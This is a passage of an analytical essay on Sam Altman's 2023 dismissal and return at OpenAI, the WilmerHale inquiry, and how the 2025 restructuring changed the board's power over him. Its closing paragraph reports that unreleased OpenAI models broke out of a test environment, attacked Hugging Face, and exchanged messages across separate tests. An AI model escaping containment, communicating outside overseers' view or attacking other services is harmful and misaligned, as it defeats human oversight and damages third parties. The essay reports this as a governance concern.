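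She also signed the staff letter, though how early is unclear. Field calls her the first signatory, while Farrow and Marantz write that she "eventually" signed. Both accounts could be right if her name was at the top of the list but others had signed before her. Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning because "Ilya signed our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the team, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

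At the trial, Toner said that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had not told her team that her own complaints had helped cause it. She also said that Murati had wanted the board to make the decision legitimate, when Murati's own support would have done the most to legitimize it. According to Field, Toner added that Murati had been waiting to find out how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

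Toner is probably right about Murati's influence. If Murati, the interim chief executive, had told the staff on Friday evening that she had raised serious concerns herself, the four directors would not have seemed to be acting on a whim. But Toner also had an interest in blaming someone else for the board's failure to explain itself.

Murati says she wanted Altman to manage better, not to leave. She testified that her complaints were "completely management related". According to Bensinger and Babu (2026), she said under oath that Altman was at times deceptive, that she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". These views are compatible. A less flattering explanation for her wanting him to stay is that she was afraid of him. A person with knowledge of the conversation told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had told her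 his allies were "finding bad things" about those who had moved against him. Altman does not recall this.

### What the investors could do

Microsoft could not vote on who ran OpenAI, but OpenAI depended on it for money and computing power. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony, Microsoft had provided cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers in addition to its $13 billion. In return, it had an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could also sell its own. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, and it had a say in major decisions that affected how the technology was sold.

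OpenAI could not train or run its models without enormous computing power, so any new chief executive would have needed Microsoft's goodwill from the first day. The licence and the embedded employees had already given Microsoft some of the knowledge it would need to carry on alone, which it had deliberately sought. In a 2022 email quoted by WIRED, Nadella complained about spending so much and having no "control of destiny", and called for an agreement that would give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how.

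The job offers gave Microsoft a way to get the people it lacked. They also gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together, under Altman, which made their vague threat to leave specific. Nadella therefore did not have to demand anything of the directors, and Microsoft stood to do fairly well whether or not Altman returned to OpenAI. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported on the Monday that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose his return.

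Microsoft also helped choose the directors' successors, though it had no right to appoint any director. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible board members and vetoed at least two. He described this as making suggestions.

Thrive had simpler leverage over OpenAI, a planned purchase of employees' shares. Farrow and Marantz report that within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive paused the purchase and suggested that it would go through only if he returned. "We just immediately went to war," Kushner told them. The condition gave every employee with shares to sell a financial reason to want Altman back, even if they didn't admire him or had never met him.

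Press reports from that week name Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital among the other funds that pushed for his return. Some investors considered suing or writing their stakes down to zero. A lawsuit would have been slow, and its success was doubtful because the investors had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns. Write-downs were a more immediate threat, since OpenAI would soon need to raise money again and other investors would notice them.

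### If Altman had asked the staff to stay

None of this quite proves that Altman had no control over the outcome. It might have been different if, on the Saturday, he had told the staff to stay and work for whoever the board appointed.

The directors would have had a better chance of prevailing than the outcome suggests, because they held out for some time against nearly everyone. By Monday night, 747 people had signed the letter, and the directors still had not resigned. Murati had told Altman that sending it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". Toner testified that the directors also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which she thought worth considering "among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026).

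The staff's threat in the letter, that they might follow Altman to Microsoft, also depended on his willingness to lead them there. If he had declined Nadella's offer, they would have been threatening to take jobs they did not want at a company they disliked, under an unnamed manager. Some would have gone to other laboratories or started their own, but it is hard to believe that 745 would have signed. Murati, who by her own account was trying to stop the company from collapsing, would have had much less reason to fight the board and might have remained interim chief executive.

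Altman knew the letter was useful to him, since he asked Murati during the night whether it was time to send it. In the same exchange he offered to "just walk away" if that would help.

An appeal from Altman would not have solved everything. Thrive could still have refused to buy, and staff who had just lost a large payment would have blamed the directors, who would still have had no explanation to give. Microsoft's goodwill would have depended on how well the new leadership reassured it. Although this is a guess, OpenAI would probably have ended up smaller, with angrier staff and its board still in place. If so, staff and investors could force the board to give way partly because Altman let them.

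His failure to ask his supporters to accept the board's decision is still only weak evidence of a power motive, because few executives who believed that a board had wronged them would spend the weekend making that appeal. Outsiders would have learned much more from such an appeal than from its absence, just as they learn more when an executive accepts a dismissal than when he resists it.

### Loyalty that a leader builds

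A critic can accept that staff and investors applied the pressure described above and still blame Altman for it, because his own actions led them to depend on him. He had negotiated with Microsoft, raised the money and led the company through earlier share sales at rising prices. A leader who wants to be impossible to remove does not need special voting shares if he can ensure that the company would fall apart without him. On this view, the revolt resulted from years of ambition, and the board discovered too late that its right to remove him gave it very little power.

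Some evidence suggests that people close to Altman encouraged the revolt while it was happening. According to Piedmont Exedra's report from the eighth day of the trial, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." This is hearsay, and anyone dismissed without warning or reasons might say the same thing to colleagues in anger.

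OpenAI also had more power over its staff's money than most of them probably realised. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, said that under the company's exit papers he would lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) unless he promised never to criticise the company. Such terms make employees dependent, but they are a poor explanation for the letter because employees could not have been frightened by a clause they had not yet seen.

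Success produces the same dependence, which weakens the objection. Startups usually pay people partly in shares, and investors usually trust the person who has made them money. If a board fired a chief executive who did the job very well and had no appetite for power, the staff would also want him back and investors would also doubt anyone else. The company's dependence on Altman in November 2023 therefore fits both explanations about equally well.

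Drafts of the tender offer from before 17 November would be better evidence, because they would show whether anyone had already tied it to Altman's employment and whether he had asked for that. If he had requested the condition in advance, it would look like a defence against the board, but if Thrive thought of it on the Friday evening, it was Thrive's own tactic. Farrow and Marantz's account suggests that it was Thrive's idea, but they describe only what Thrive did after the dismissal.

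It would also help to know whether Altman had let anyone else become important. A leader who does not mind being replaceable introduces his deputies to the main investors and lets them handle negotiations. According to Field, Murati wrote most of the messages between her and Nadella that weekend, while Altman and Nadella were drafting public statements together. This suggests Microsoft dealt with OpenAI mainly through Altman. It does not show that he kept it that way on purpose, and Nadella had already decided whom he wanted to deal with.

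The most useful evidence about the staff's motives would be a record of when each person signed and what they stood to gain. If people with nothing to sell in the tender offer signed as early as those with millions at stake, money was not the main reason. An anonymous poll would have let staff answer without pressure from colleagues, but nobody is known to have taken one.

The choices staff made later, once they were free to choose, also help show why they supported Altman. Sutskever and Murati did as much as anyone at OpenAI to bring him back, and both later left and founded AI companies. In November 2023, they seem to have been supporting the company's survival more than Altman himself. Two people are too few to represent the 745 signatories. A fair test would count how many of those who sold their shares after his return stayed once they no longer needed the money.

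## What Altman himself did during the crisis and the inquiry

Altman's own conduct is better evidence of his motive than his return, which depended on what hundreds of employees and a few investors wanted. The three explanations predict different conduct.

| | If he wanted control | If he was protecting the mission | If staff and investors decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the five days | He campaigns for his return | He campaigns to save the company, even without him | He waits while others campaign |
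| New directors | He looks for people who will not oppose him | He accepts independent people who could dismiss him | He takes whomever the others agree on |
| An inquiry into his conduct | He avoids it or tries to steer it | He accepts it and wants the findings known | No clear prediction |

### The first day

Altman testified that the dismissal shocked him. According to Lopatto's (2026) live notes of his testimony, he told the directors "this is a terrible way to execute it". He warned that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and the directors answered that it was too late to stop. He then went to Brockman's house to work out how to stabilise OpenAI.

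In these remarks he objected to the directors' method but did not dispute their right to dismiss him. According to Zvi, Altman also told the directors on the call that he would help with the transition. The same day he posted on X that he "loved" his time at OpenAI. He has since claimed that he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought back and drew him in.

If so, he accepted it for less than a day. Altman texted Nadella at about 7:42 on Saturday morning that he was on a call with the board, according to documents from Musk's lawsuit reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. The directors themselves seem to have raised the possibility of his return. Altman has said that two of them phoned him that day about returning, and Field reports that early on Monday he asked Murati why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati was in touch with the directors and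 could have corrected him, so the message is fairly good evidence that they had invited him to negotiate. A leader with no special interest in power might well have taken the directors' call.

### The campaign from Altman's house

Farrow and Marantz describe what Altman called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, which they say began on the Friday. The investor Ron Conway, the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and the crisis-communications manager Chris Lehane joined by video and phone, sometimes for hours a day. Lawyers worked in a room next to Altman's bedroom. Lehane pressed for an aggressive social-media campaign, and Chesky passed criticism of the board to the journalist Kara Swisher. Altman recalls stopping for Negronis at six each evening and telling people to relax, but he also says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

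Zvi points out that this does not fit Altman's claim that he meant to accept the dismissal. It also rules out the simplest form of the pressure explanation, in which he waited while staff and investors fought for him.

Altman was leading a campaign that would probably have existed in some form without him, because other people did a good deal on their own initiative. Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that would "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion.

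The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's second-hand description of calls about "an evil coup." If the description is accurate, Altman made calls as well as answering them, though Scott's email suggests that employees often made the first contact. Lehane, who is on Altman's side, has also called the dismissal a coup. He blames effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and in which many people see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. His use of the word makes the reports more believable but doesn't show who made the calls. Even if Altman made them, a leader trying to save the company would have had as much reason to rally its staff as one trying to keep his power.

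In March 2024, Zvi called Altman's decision to fight very unusual. He compared it with the removals of chief executives at Uber and WeWork, and with Altman's own departure from Y Combinator, where he did not fight in the same way. However, Farrow and Marantz report that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, told people Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice, which Altman denies. Two other companies are also too few to establish how often dismissed chief executives fight.

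Zvi also observes that Altman could have left, raised money for chip factories, energy or a rival AI company, and taken a founder's stake. Investors would probably have let him set a new company's rules, including special voting shares for himself. Instead he fought to return to a company whose board could dismiss him again, which is some evidence that he did not want unchecked authority. The evidence is limited because a new company would have started years behind. Someone who wanted power over AI in particular might prefer partial control of the leading company to complete control of a small one.

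### What he told Murati

Altman's messages to Murati on the Sunday night are the best evidence of what he would accept. He wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". He added that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". Around 2:30 a.m. he asked to join the directors' meeting, and Murati said they did not want him there. He then asked what would make it better and offered to walk away.

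Of everything Altman said during the five days, his offer to walk away best supports the view that he acted from conviction rather than ambition, because it would have let the company survive without him. It would be stronger evidence if he had made it to the directors before they chose his replacement, but he made it to an ally, and in the same message he worried about "crazy lawsuits against me". Microsoft had also prepared a place for him by then, so he could have left OpenAI without giving up AI research or the colleagues who wanted to follow him.

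The board configuration Altman rejected could be more revealing than the offer, but nobody has disclosed it. If D'Angelo proposed bringing him back under an independent board, Altman's refusal put the company at greater risk to get better terms. If the proposal kept all four directors in place, few executives would have accepted it.

### The directors he wanted gone

Farrow and Marantz report a series of increasingly tense calls in which Altman demanded the resignations of the directors who had dismissed him. He said his first thought about returning was that he would have to clean up the directors' mess in a "crazy cloud of suspicion". When the directors pressed him on one call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he answered, "I can't change my personality," according to people on the call. Altman does not recall saying this and suggests he may have meant that he tries to be "a unifying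 force". One board member took it as an admission that he lied and would not stop. The remark is ambiguous and Altman was under great strain, so it doesn't settle anything.

Altman's demand that directors resign is also weak evidence on its own. An executive who wanted power would have made that demand, but so would one who thought the directors were wrecking the company. Even an executive who cared about neither power nor the company would hesitate to work for four people who had just fired him without giving a proper reason.

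This carries more weight because Altman had already tried to remove two of the four directors that year. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's deposition about an email Altman sent the board in April 2023. Altman wrote that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, offered access to several companies' language models through its product Poe. Toner testified that the board had already agreed to draw the line at companies training their own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. When she objected, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

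Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed D'Angelo from the board. She said she later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. That is her inference about their motives. A director whose business sells access to a competitor's models does have a conflict of interest, and a reasonable chief executive might dislike it. But Altman's change of reasons is more suspicious than his complaint about Poe.

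The second attempt, in October, concerned Toner, and McCauley has since supported Toner's account of it under oath. In the passage Heath quotes, a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman was dismissed partly because he had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave, and she answered yes. McCauley knows first-hand what she said about Toner, but she presumably learned from other directors what Altman told them. Her answer greatly strengthens the directors' account of October, which had rested largely on anonymous sources.

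Anger at the dismissal cannot explain attempts that came before it. A settled belief that these directors were unfit would explain all three attempts, but it doesn't explain misquoting one director to remove another.

### Choosing the new board

On Tuesday 21 November Altman exchanged messages with Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors, and asked whether particular people would be acceptable to Microsoft. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* gives most of the names, which appeared in an unredacted exhibit during Nadella's testimony. Nadella vetoed two people, Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to competitors. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion.

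Pressure explains this consultation better than ambition or conviction does, since Altman could hardly complete a deal that Microsoft opposed. A man who wanted to be free of other people's control would not normally invite his largest investor, even a friendly one, to veto his supervisors. The invitation should also have made anyone devoted to nonprofit control uncomfortable, because the structure was meant to keep investors from choosing the directors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

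Altman's final proposal was a three-person board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. He added that Taylor would handle the investigation. Smith warned him that Summers, whom Smith called "so mercurial" and too risky, would then decide Altman's future. Altman replied that he would accept it "given my conversations with him", and then wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

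He wrote that privately and under pressure, so it is better evidence of his motives than anything he has published about them. It suggests that he disliked the terms and accepted them to rescue the company. But he was writing to Microsoft, which wanted to hear that, and his mention of conversations with Summers shows that he had first sounded out one of the people who would later judge him.

McCauley testified that she was not sure Taylor, whom Altman had proposed for the board earlier in 2023, could make decisions about Altman impartially. She recalled, with some hesitation, that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor at the time and that Taylor may himself have mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman. Such a disclosure would be to Taylor's credit, though it would also confirm the connection. Taylor and Summers were about to oversee an inquiry into Altman's dismissal when he thanked them and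 Chesky, in a message to staff that OpenAI published on his return, for putting "their lives on hold" to support the mission.

### What he gave up to return

Altman returned without a board seat. An earlier plan may have included one for him, since Nadella asked him that Tuesday whether the board would still be Summers, one other person "and you three".

Giving up his board seat made Altman legally easier to remove than he had been on the morning of 17 November, because he lost a director's right to notice of meetings and the power to block decisions made without a meeting. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, any two of the three new directors could dismiss him at a meeting he didn't know about.

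Altman gave up formal protection when he needed it least. The new directors had the power to remove him but were unlikely to use it, because they had just seen nearly the whole staff threaten to leave over his dismissal. OpenAI also called them the "new initial board", which suggested that its membership would soon change.

Keeping D'Angelo was probably a harder concession. Altman had tried to move him off the board in April, and D'Angelo had later voted to dismiss Altman and knew the evidence behind that decision. D'Angelo could not outvote Taylor and Summers, but he could tell them what the previous board had seen. A leader determined to remove everyone able to check him would have resisted this, but Altman included D'Angelo in his own proposal. Altman may have had no choice, since the departing directors had to agree to the terms.

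In his message to staff, Altman said the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me", though he had the job back by then and had nothing to lose by saying so. The remark fits poorly with the argument that only his return could save OpenAI, but the danger that week was that people would leave, not that those who stayed would be incapable.

Of Altman's concessions, agreeing to an inquiry should best distinguish ambition from conviction, because someone who thinks incompetent directors have wronged him has good reason to want an outsider to examine the facts. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman fought to avoid any outside investigation and told two people that its mere existence would make him look guilty. Altman denies this. They write that he agreed only after the departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving.

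Their account rests on anonymous sources, and innocent people also dislike being investigated. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 70% of leaders with a power motive would resist such an inquiry, and 50% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, which raises a 30% estimate to 37.5% if the resistance is certain, and to a lower figure if it is only reported. Altman's text about Taylor handling the investigation is much firmer evidence, but it shows milder conduct. He helped choose who would judge him, though somebody had to propose a name.

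### The WilmerHale inquiry

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the inquiry. In December 2023 they interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, known for its internal investigations of Enron and WorldCom. Altman is not known to have helped choose the lawyers, but he had proposed both directors who chose them. D'Angelo, who would have been a witness, did not sit on the committee.

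OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. To examine the events around the dismissal, WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews, some with the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI, the lawyers also considered management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and others they found themselves.

WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

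Conduct that did not mandate Altman's removal could still have justified it, because very little short of serious wrongdoing would oblige a board to dismiss its chief executive. One person close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it had not found Altman to be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity".

Other findings favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement, including its charge about candour, accurately gave their reasons. This means that the directors were not hiding another motive, though it does not establish that the charge was true. Taylor told reporters that the review found that the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). OpenAI's official account is therefore hard to reconcile with the story of a coup.

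The finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety looks weaker now than it did in 2024. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and three of them concerned what Altman had said, or failed to say, about safety reviews. Both accounts can be right if the directors were worried about his truthfulness and not about the models. But OpenAI's summary left out the role of safety reviews in the decision.

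Critics say the inquiry was too narrow and made it too hard for people to speak freely. Six people close to it told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee believed the investigators wanted to acquit Altman, and said they cared about the crisis and "not the history of his integrity". A person interviewed by WilmerHale said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report that Zvi quotes. Employees who still worked for Altman would have had good reason to keep quiet. Some of the lawyers involved called the inquiry independent and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough.

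OpenAI published about 800 words on the inquiry but no report. People involved later told Farrow and Marantz that nobody had written one, although OODA Loop's account from that March refers to a report that the lawyers had submitted. WilmerHale briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly because the two directors' personal lawyers advised against putting the findings in writing. Taylor said the briefings made a formal report unnecessary. By comparison, the law firm that investigated Uber in 2017 released a thirteen-page summary to the public.

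Without a written report, later directors could learn the findings only if someone briefed them. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". But Altman was stating a belief, and one unnamed person's denial doesn't prove he knew it was wrong. A list of who attended the briefings would show whether the belief was correct.

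Zvi calls the investigation "mostly fake". If he is right, this counts mainly against Taylor and Summers, who controlled it. No evidence has emerged that Altman set its scope or asked the lawyers not to write anything down. He is also not known to have asked for a full report, though someone confident that the facts would clear him might have. Zvi acknowledged in 2024 that Altman could not have been sure of the result until late in the process, because directors running a serious inquiry would have had good reason not to tell him how it was going. Altman therefore took some risk by accepting the investigation.

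### Back on the board

OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board on the same day as the inquiry's result. He had been without a seat for about three and a half months. Three others joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in November; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

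Altman's return to the board fits all three explanations. Chief executives usually sit on their own boards, and nobody has shown that Altman demanded the seat. With seven directors, he would also need three others to form a majority. Zvi saw no strong known ties between Altman and the three newcomers and did not think Altman fully controlled the board. He worried that none of the newcomers seemed to know much about AI, which would make it hard for them to question what Altman told them about it.

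Altman's apology that day was limited. He said he could have handled a dispute with a former director, presumably Toner, "with more grace and care", but he also complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm OpenAI, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. At the trial two years later, The Mendocino Voice reported, he would not concede that the directors had dismissed him for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, as an honest man wrongly accused would also do.

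Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Zvi quoted in March 2024, predicted that people loyal to Altman would gradually replace the other directors until he had a secure majority. This can be only partly checked, because loyalty is hard to judge from a list of names. But according to GeekWire's list, the nonprofit's board in May 2026 still included D'Angelo, whom Altman had twice tried to remove, and Brockman had not returned to it. If Altman had set out to remove everyone who had opposed him from the board, D'Angelo should have been among the first removed.

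## What the restructuring did to the board's power over the chief executive

A chief executive can escape a board's control without replacing any directors if the rules that give the directors their power change. OpenAI changed those rules in October 2025, after a year of argument. An earlier plan, from December 2024, would have ended nonprofit control. Investors, regulators and OpenAI's own leaders each wanted different parts of the change, so the terms the leaders chose freely are much better evidence of what they wanted than the terms outsiders demanded.

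### What the investors asked for

The capped-profit arm offered investors no ordinary shares, and it became harder to attract them on those terms as OpenAI needed more money. In a post on its structure, OpenAI (2024) said that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence. In a letter to employees published in May 2025, Altman wrote of needing hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions (OpenAI, 2025).

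The main evidence about the investors' terms is OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI told him that many potential investors had stayed out of its recent funding rounds because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on "near-term structure changes". OpenAI argued that if it could not change, it would fall behind richer competitors such as Google, which planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year.

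OpenAI wrote the letter to defend the restructuring and did not name any investor, sum or deadline for these conditions. The letter is still useful evidence of what the investors objected to. They wanted ordinary shares, and nothing in the letter suggests that they also wanted the charity's directors to lose the power to dismiss the chief executive. They did have a reason to want that, because in November 2023 a board they could not vote out came close to losing the company's entire staff.

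### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. This company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

In its post, OpenAI gave two reasons for the plan that concern the board's power. The first was that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning fewer custom-made arrangements. Nonprofit control was the most unusual arrangement OpenAI had. The second was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", so the plan would have changed whom the directors served as well as what the investors owned.

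Under this plan, the charity's directors could no longer have dismissed Altman. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder. But Altman might still have been supervised. He held no shares, so he would have answered to a board chosen by investors. Some of them had fought to bring him back in 2023, but any of them could later have turned against him.

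Whether this would have made Altman safer depended on how OpenAI distributed the votes, which the plan did not explain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that OpenAI's former head of AI policy, Miles Brundage, listed the missing details on voting rights as one of the proposal's problems. He also worried that a well-funded nonprofit would serve as cover for the business to become a "normal company". A leader with a strong power motive might have used the conversion to ask for shares with extra votes, as many founders do, but Altman is not known to have asked for any.

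OpenAI presented the plan as its board's work, and no public document shows who first suggested ending nonprofit control. Altman was almost certainly involved, since he was both a director and the chief executive, but that doesn't show the idea was his.

### The reversal

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing the conversion on 9 October 2024, when news of it came out. Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, had similar authority because OpenAI held charitable assets there. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect those assets, and critics at Not For Private Gain published an open letter the same month.

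Musk's attempt to take over OpenAI had meanwhile given it another reason to keep the nonprofit powerful. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend him off. The newspaper noted that companies commonly issue such rights to "entrench the power of founders". The same votes can therefore protect a charity's mission or the people who run the business, depending on who sits on the charity's board.

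On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Taylor, the board's chairman, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, and Altman told employees the same. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) more directly attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither OpenAI nor the regulators describe the decision as Altman's idea, so it would be a mistake to count it as power he gave up voluntarily.

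In his letter, Altman criticised concentrated power. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought AI should belong only to "a few trusted people", and he said he now wanted to put it in everyone's hands. Giving more people access to AI would not change who may overrule the head of OpenAI, and one person could still decide what the product is.

In a follow-up letter after the May announcement, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would not have the primary duty to the charitable mission that OpenAI's existing operating agreement imposed. The plan stayed under negotiation until the autumn. In September, OpenAI said that under a non-binding agreement with Microsoft, the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

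### Who can remove whom

The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general did not object, but they made their consent conditional on a list of terms. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that OpenAI signed and cannot end alone, sets out those terms.

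The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation's board can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. OpenAI's letter to Bonta said it could do so "at any time, for any reason". OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines
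- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. It must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court but does not give it an automatic veto.

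These terms don't specifically cover dismissing a chief executive. In a Delaware corporation, the company's own board normally makes that decision, so the Foundation can now remove Altman only indirectly. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss him themselves. If the Foundation's directors wanted him out today and OpenAI Group's board refused, the Foundation would have to replace enough of that board's members and rely on the new ones to dismiss him.

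For now, this extra step matters less than it seems because the two boards have nearly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman. All but Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also joined the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. In September, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano only to its own board. The Foundation therefore has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the company's entire board.

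If both boards decide by simple majority, five of the nine company directors can dismiss Altman. If only four want to, they lose that vote, but with the support of Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, they would have six of its eleven votes, enough to replace the company directors who disagree. If fewer than four of the shared directors wanted Altman gone, Kolter and Christiano's votes would not give them a majority.

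A director who serves on both boards also owes two different duties. At the Foundation, the director's duty is to the mission. At OpenAI Group, the director must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other affected people, except on "safety and security issues", where only the mission counts. In November 2023 Toner could say that destroying OpenAI might be consistent with its mission, because she had to consider only the mission. Today, an OpenAI Group director deciding whether to dismiss a dishonest chief executive would also have to consider what shareholders would lose, unless dishonesty counts as one of the "safety and security issues", a phrase nobody has publicly defined.

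The California Department of Justice addressed the conflict by requiring yearly training for directors who sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, is doubtful. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the October terms were stronger than earlier proposals but that with so many shared directors, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Olson (2026) similarly judges, in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, that the new directors are pressing harder for investor returns and that another sudden dismissal is unlikely.

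Shareholders also gained the power to remove directors of OpenAI Group for the first time. According to Not For Private Gain, removal takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the directors against its wishes in any twelve months. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share has one vote and the threshold counts every share, opponents of the Foundation would need about 67% of the shares, out of the 74% it does not own. They could not reach that without Microsoft, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

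This right is too hard to use to be much of a threat to Altman. It is a greater threat to a director who puts the mission ahead of returns, which is why the critics dislike it. They also point out that if most Foundation directors became loyal to the company first, the main effect of Class N would be to protect those directors from large shareholders. Altman would then have less to fear from investors, and the arrangement the regulators demanded could leave him more secure than OpenAI's original December plan would have.

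### What the safety committee can stop

The Foundation's clearest power over Altman's decisions is over the release of AI models. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's own rules an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow a release, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release. California also required a contract between the two organisations that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions.

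Toner and Murati had both complained that Altman wrongly told people a model could skip the older Deployment Safety Board. To skip that board, a chief executive mainly had to persuade his colleagues. The present committee consists of directors, and its authority is set out in a signed agreement with a state, so evading it would carry a larger legal risk.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more data before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and adds that he reported no pushback. This is some of the best evidence that the company accepts oversight in practice. However, Kolter did not explain which models he meant or how much the delays set the company back, and a delay of a few days is much easier to accept than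 one that lets a competitor launch first.

Like the directors of 2023, the safety committee can only act on what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the review by Not For Private Gain, agents from supposedly separate tests had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to an evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this before the attack. The models were unreleased, so the power to halt releases would not have been enough to prevent the attack. The committee would have had to learn of the problem early and demand safer testing.

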